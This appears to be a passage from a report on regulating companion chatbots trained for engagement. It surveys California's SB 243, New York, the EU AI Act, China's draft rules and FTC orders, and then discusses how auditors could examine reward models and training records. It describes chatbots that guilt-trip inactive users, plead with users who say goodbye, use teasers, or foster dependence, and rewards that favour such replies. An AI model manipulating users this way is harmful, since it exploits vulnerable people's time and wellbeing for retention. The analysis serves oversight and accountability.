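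Operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. XiaoIce's makers had set a 30-minute timeout for all users.

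None of these duties limits what training can reward. An operator can train on continuation labels, and the law doesn't forbid a chatbot from telling an adult who says goodnight that it has one more thing to say. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they follow. They don't have to report how long people talk to the chatbot or what the model was trained to do.

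CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) reproduces earlier drafts of the bill, which went further by requiring operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". These rewards are treats for the user, like the payouts of a slot machine, and are unrelated to the reward in reinforcement learning. The limit first protected only minors, and legislators later extended it to all users of companion chatbots.

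An analysis by the California Legislature describes the kind of chatbot that worried the bill's supporters, one that sends inactive users messages such as "I miss you" to make them feel guilty and come back.

The clause covered the chatbot's behaviour and didn't mention training. It would probably have affected training anyway, because a company that rewarded its chatbot for getting users to answer would have struggled to show that it had taken reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from encouraging answers.

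But the wording was also very broad. A chatbot that asks the woman with the bad manager what happened encourages a response, and a language tutor that suggests practising again tomorrow encourages usage. As summarised in the drafts, the limit made no exception for engagement that helps the user. A narrower clause could have targeted replies that ignore a goodbye or make the user feel guilty for leaving, which researchers have already defined and counted.

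The drafts had also required regular audits by an independent third party, with a public summary of the results. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the California Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry among the bill's supporters at that stage, and a coalition of trade organisations, including TechNet, among its opponents. Legislators removed both the engagement limit and the audits before they passed the bill, for reasons not recorded in the drafts.

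### New York, the European Union and China

New York passed a law, S-3008C, earlier in 2025. It requires reminders to adults as well as minors that the chatbot isn't human. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) describes the law's transparency and safety provisions as similar to California's. It also finds that most American proposals that year focused on transparency, safety procedures and protecting young people.

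Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban applies when distortion is either the objective or the effect, so a regulator might not have to prove the company's intent. This matters for engagement training because a model could learn a manipulative tactic that nobody intended.

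A teaser that takes up 82 seconds of someone's time almost certainly falls below the threshold of significant harm, while a chatbot that encourages a recovering addict to take heroin would probably exceed it. The hard cases lie between these, such as a companion chatbot that gradually talks someone out of seeing her friends. A regulator would have to show that the chatbot had distorted her decisions and that this caused the harm, and the studies of heavy users have not established that kind of causation.

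China's internet regulator came closest to regulating the objective itself. Its December 2025 draft rules for human-like AI services prohibited providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. The draft also included a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a ban on emotional companions obstructing users who want to leave. A company could still argue that its goal was retention and that any dependence was a side effect.

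| Rule | What it covers | Does it reach the training reward? |
|---|---|---|
| California, as enacted | Disclosure, suicide and self-harm, protections for minors | No |
| California, dropped clause | Behaviour that encourages engagement | Indirectly |
| New York | Disclosure and safety procedures | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Only through its effects |
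| China, December 2025 draft | Design goals, break reminders, freedom to leave | Yes, if dependence is the goal |

### What American regulators have asked

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots. They included Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI. The FTC asked how they make money from user engagement and how they test for harm, particularly to children. The question about engagement concerned revenue, not training. The orders were part of a study and didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

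The FTC can act against deceptive practices, which gives companies' published promises some legal force. If a company tells the public that it doesn't optimise for time spent, and its records show that it does, the agency could treat the promise as deceptive without any new law on chatbots. A company that makes no such promise avoids this risk, which unfortunately gives companies a reason not to make one.

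Companies also face private lawsuits. The law firm ZwillGen notes that plaintiffs in several cases have alleged that chatbots fostered dependency or that companies put engagement ahead of safety. California's law lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. In such cases a court can order a company to hand over relevant documents, which may eventually reveal more about training than any of the disclosure rules.

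### How could anyone prove what a model was trained for?

Outsiders can see a chatbot's replies but not the reward used to train it. Suppose that half of all companion apps train on engagement, and that 60% of those plead with users who say goodbye, compared with 30% of the other apps. Seeing an app plead would then raise the chance that it trains on engagement from 50% to only 67%. Chai would have seemed the least likely of the five manipulative apps to train on engagement if judged only by its replies to goodbyes.

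The company's own records would be much better evidence:

| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Labels used to train each reward model | Whether a 1 means that the user answered or that an annotator liked the reply |
| Instructions given to annotators | Whether they judged how helpful a reply was or how engaging |
| Weight on each reward | How much helpfulness the model could trade for engagement |
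| Rules for selecting training examples | Whether predicted engagement decided which replies the model imitated |
| A/B tests and release decisions | Whether the company kept whichever version held users longest |
| Past system prompts | Whether a habit came from an instruction |

An auditor who checked only the reward in reinforcement learning could miss most of the influence of engagement. For Meta's characters, engagement also influenced development through the annotators' judgments, the choice of training examples and the A/B tests. A reward's name can also be misleading, because a "helpfulness" score might come from a model trained on users' thumbs-up ratings.

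With access to the reward model, an auditor could also test it directly by taking a few hundred complete answers, adding a teaser to a copy of each, and checking whether the scores rise. A consistent rise would show that the reward favours teasers, even if nobody at the company had noticed.

Comparing the chatbot before and after training also requires little data. In Meta's experiment with hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. By the formula used earlier for one user's preferences, about 320 replies from each version would be enough to detect a change of that size. The comparison works only if the company has kept the earlier version and lets the auditor use it. To learn which reward caused the change, she would still need the training records or a version trained without that reward.

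*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls for regulators to require transparency in AI training. It also suggests regular independent audits of AI advertising systems and a strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that work on alignment. This separation would help only if it also covered the data, because an alignment team that trains a model on users' return visits could serve the advertising business even if the two teams never communicated.

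The most serious harms are also the hardest to audit, because a model that manipulates only a few vulnerable users can pass ordinary tests. An auditor would need conversations like the ones the model was trained on, which are among the most private records a company holds. The company could run the auditor's tests on its own servers and share only the counts, but the auditor would then need a way to check that the company had included all the conversations.
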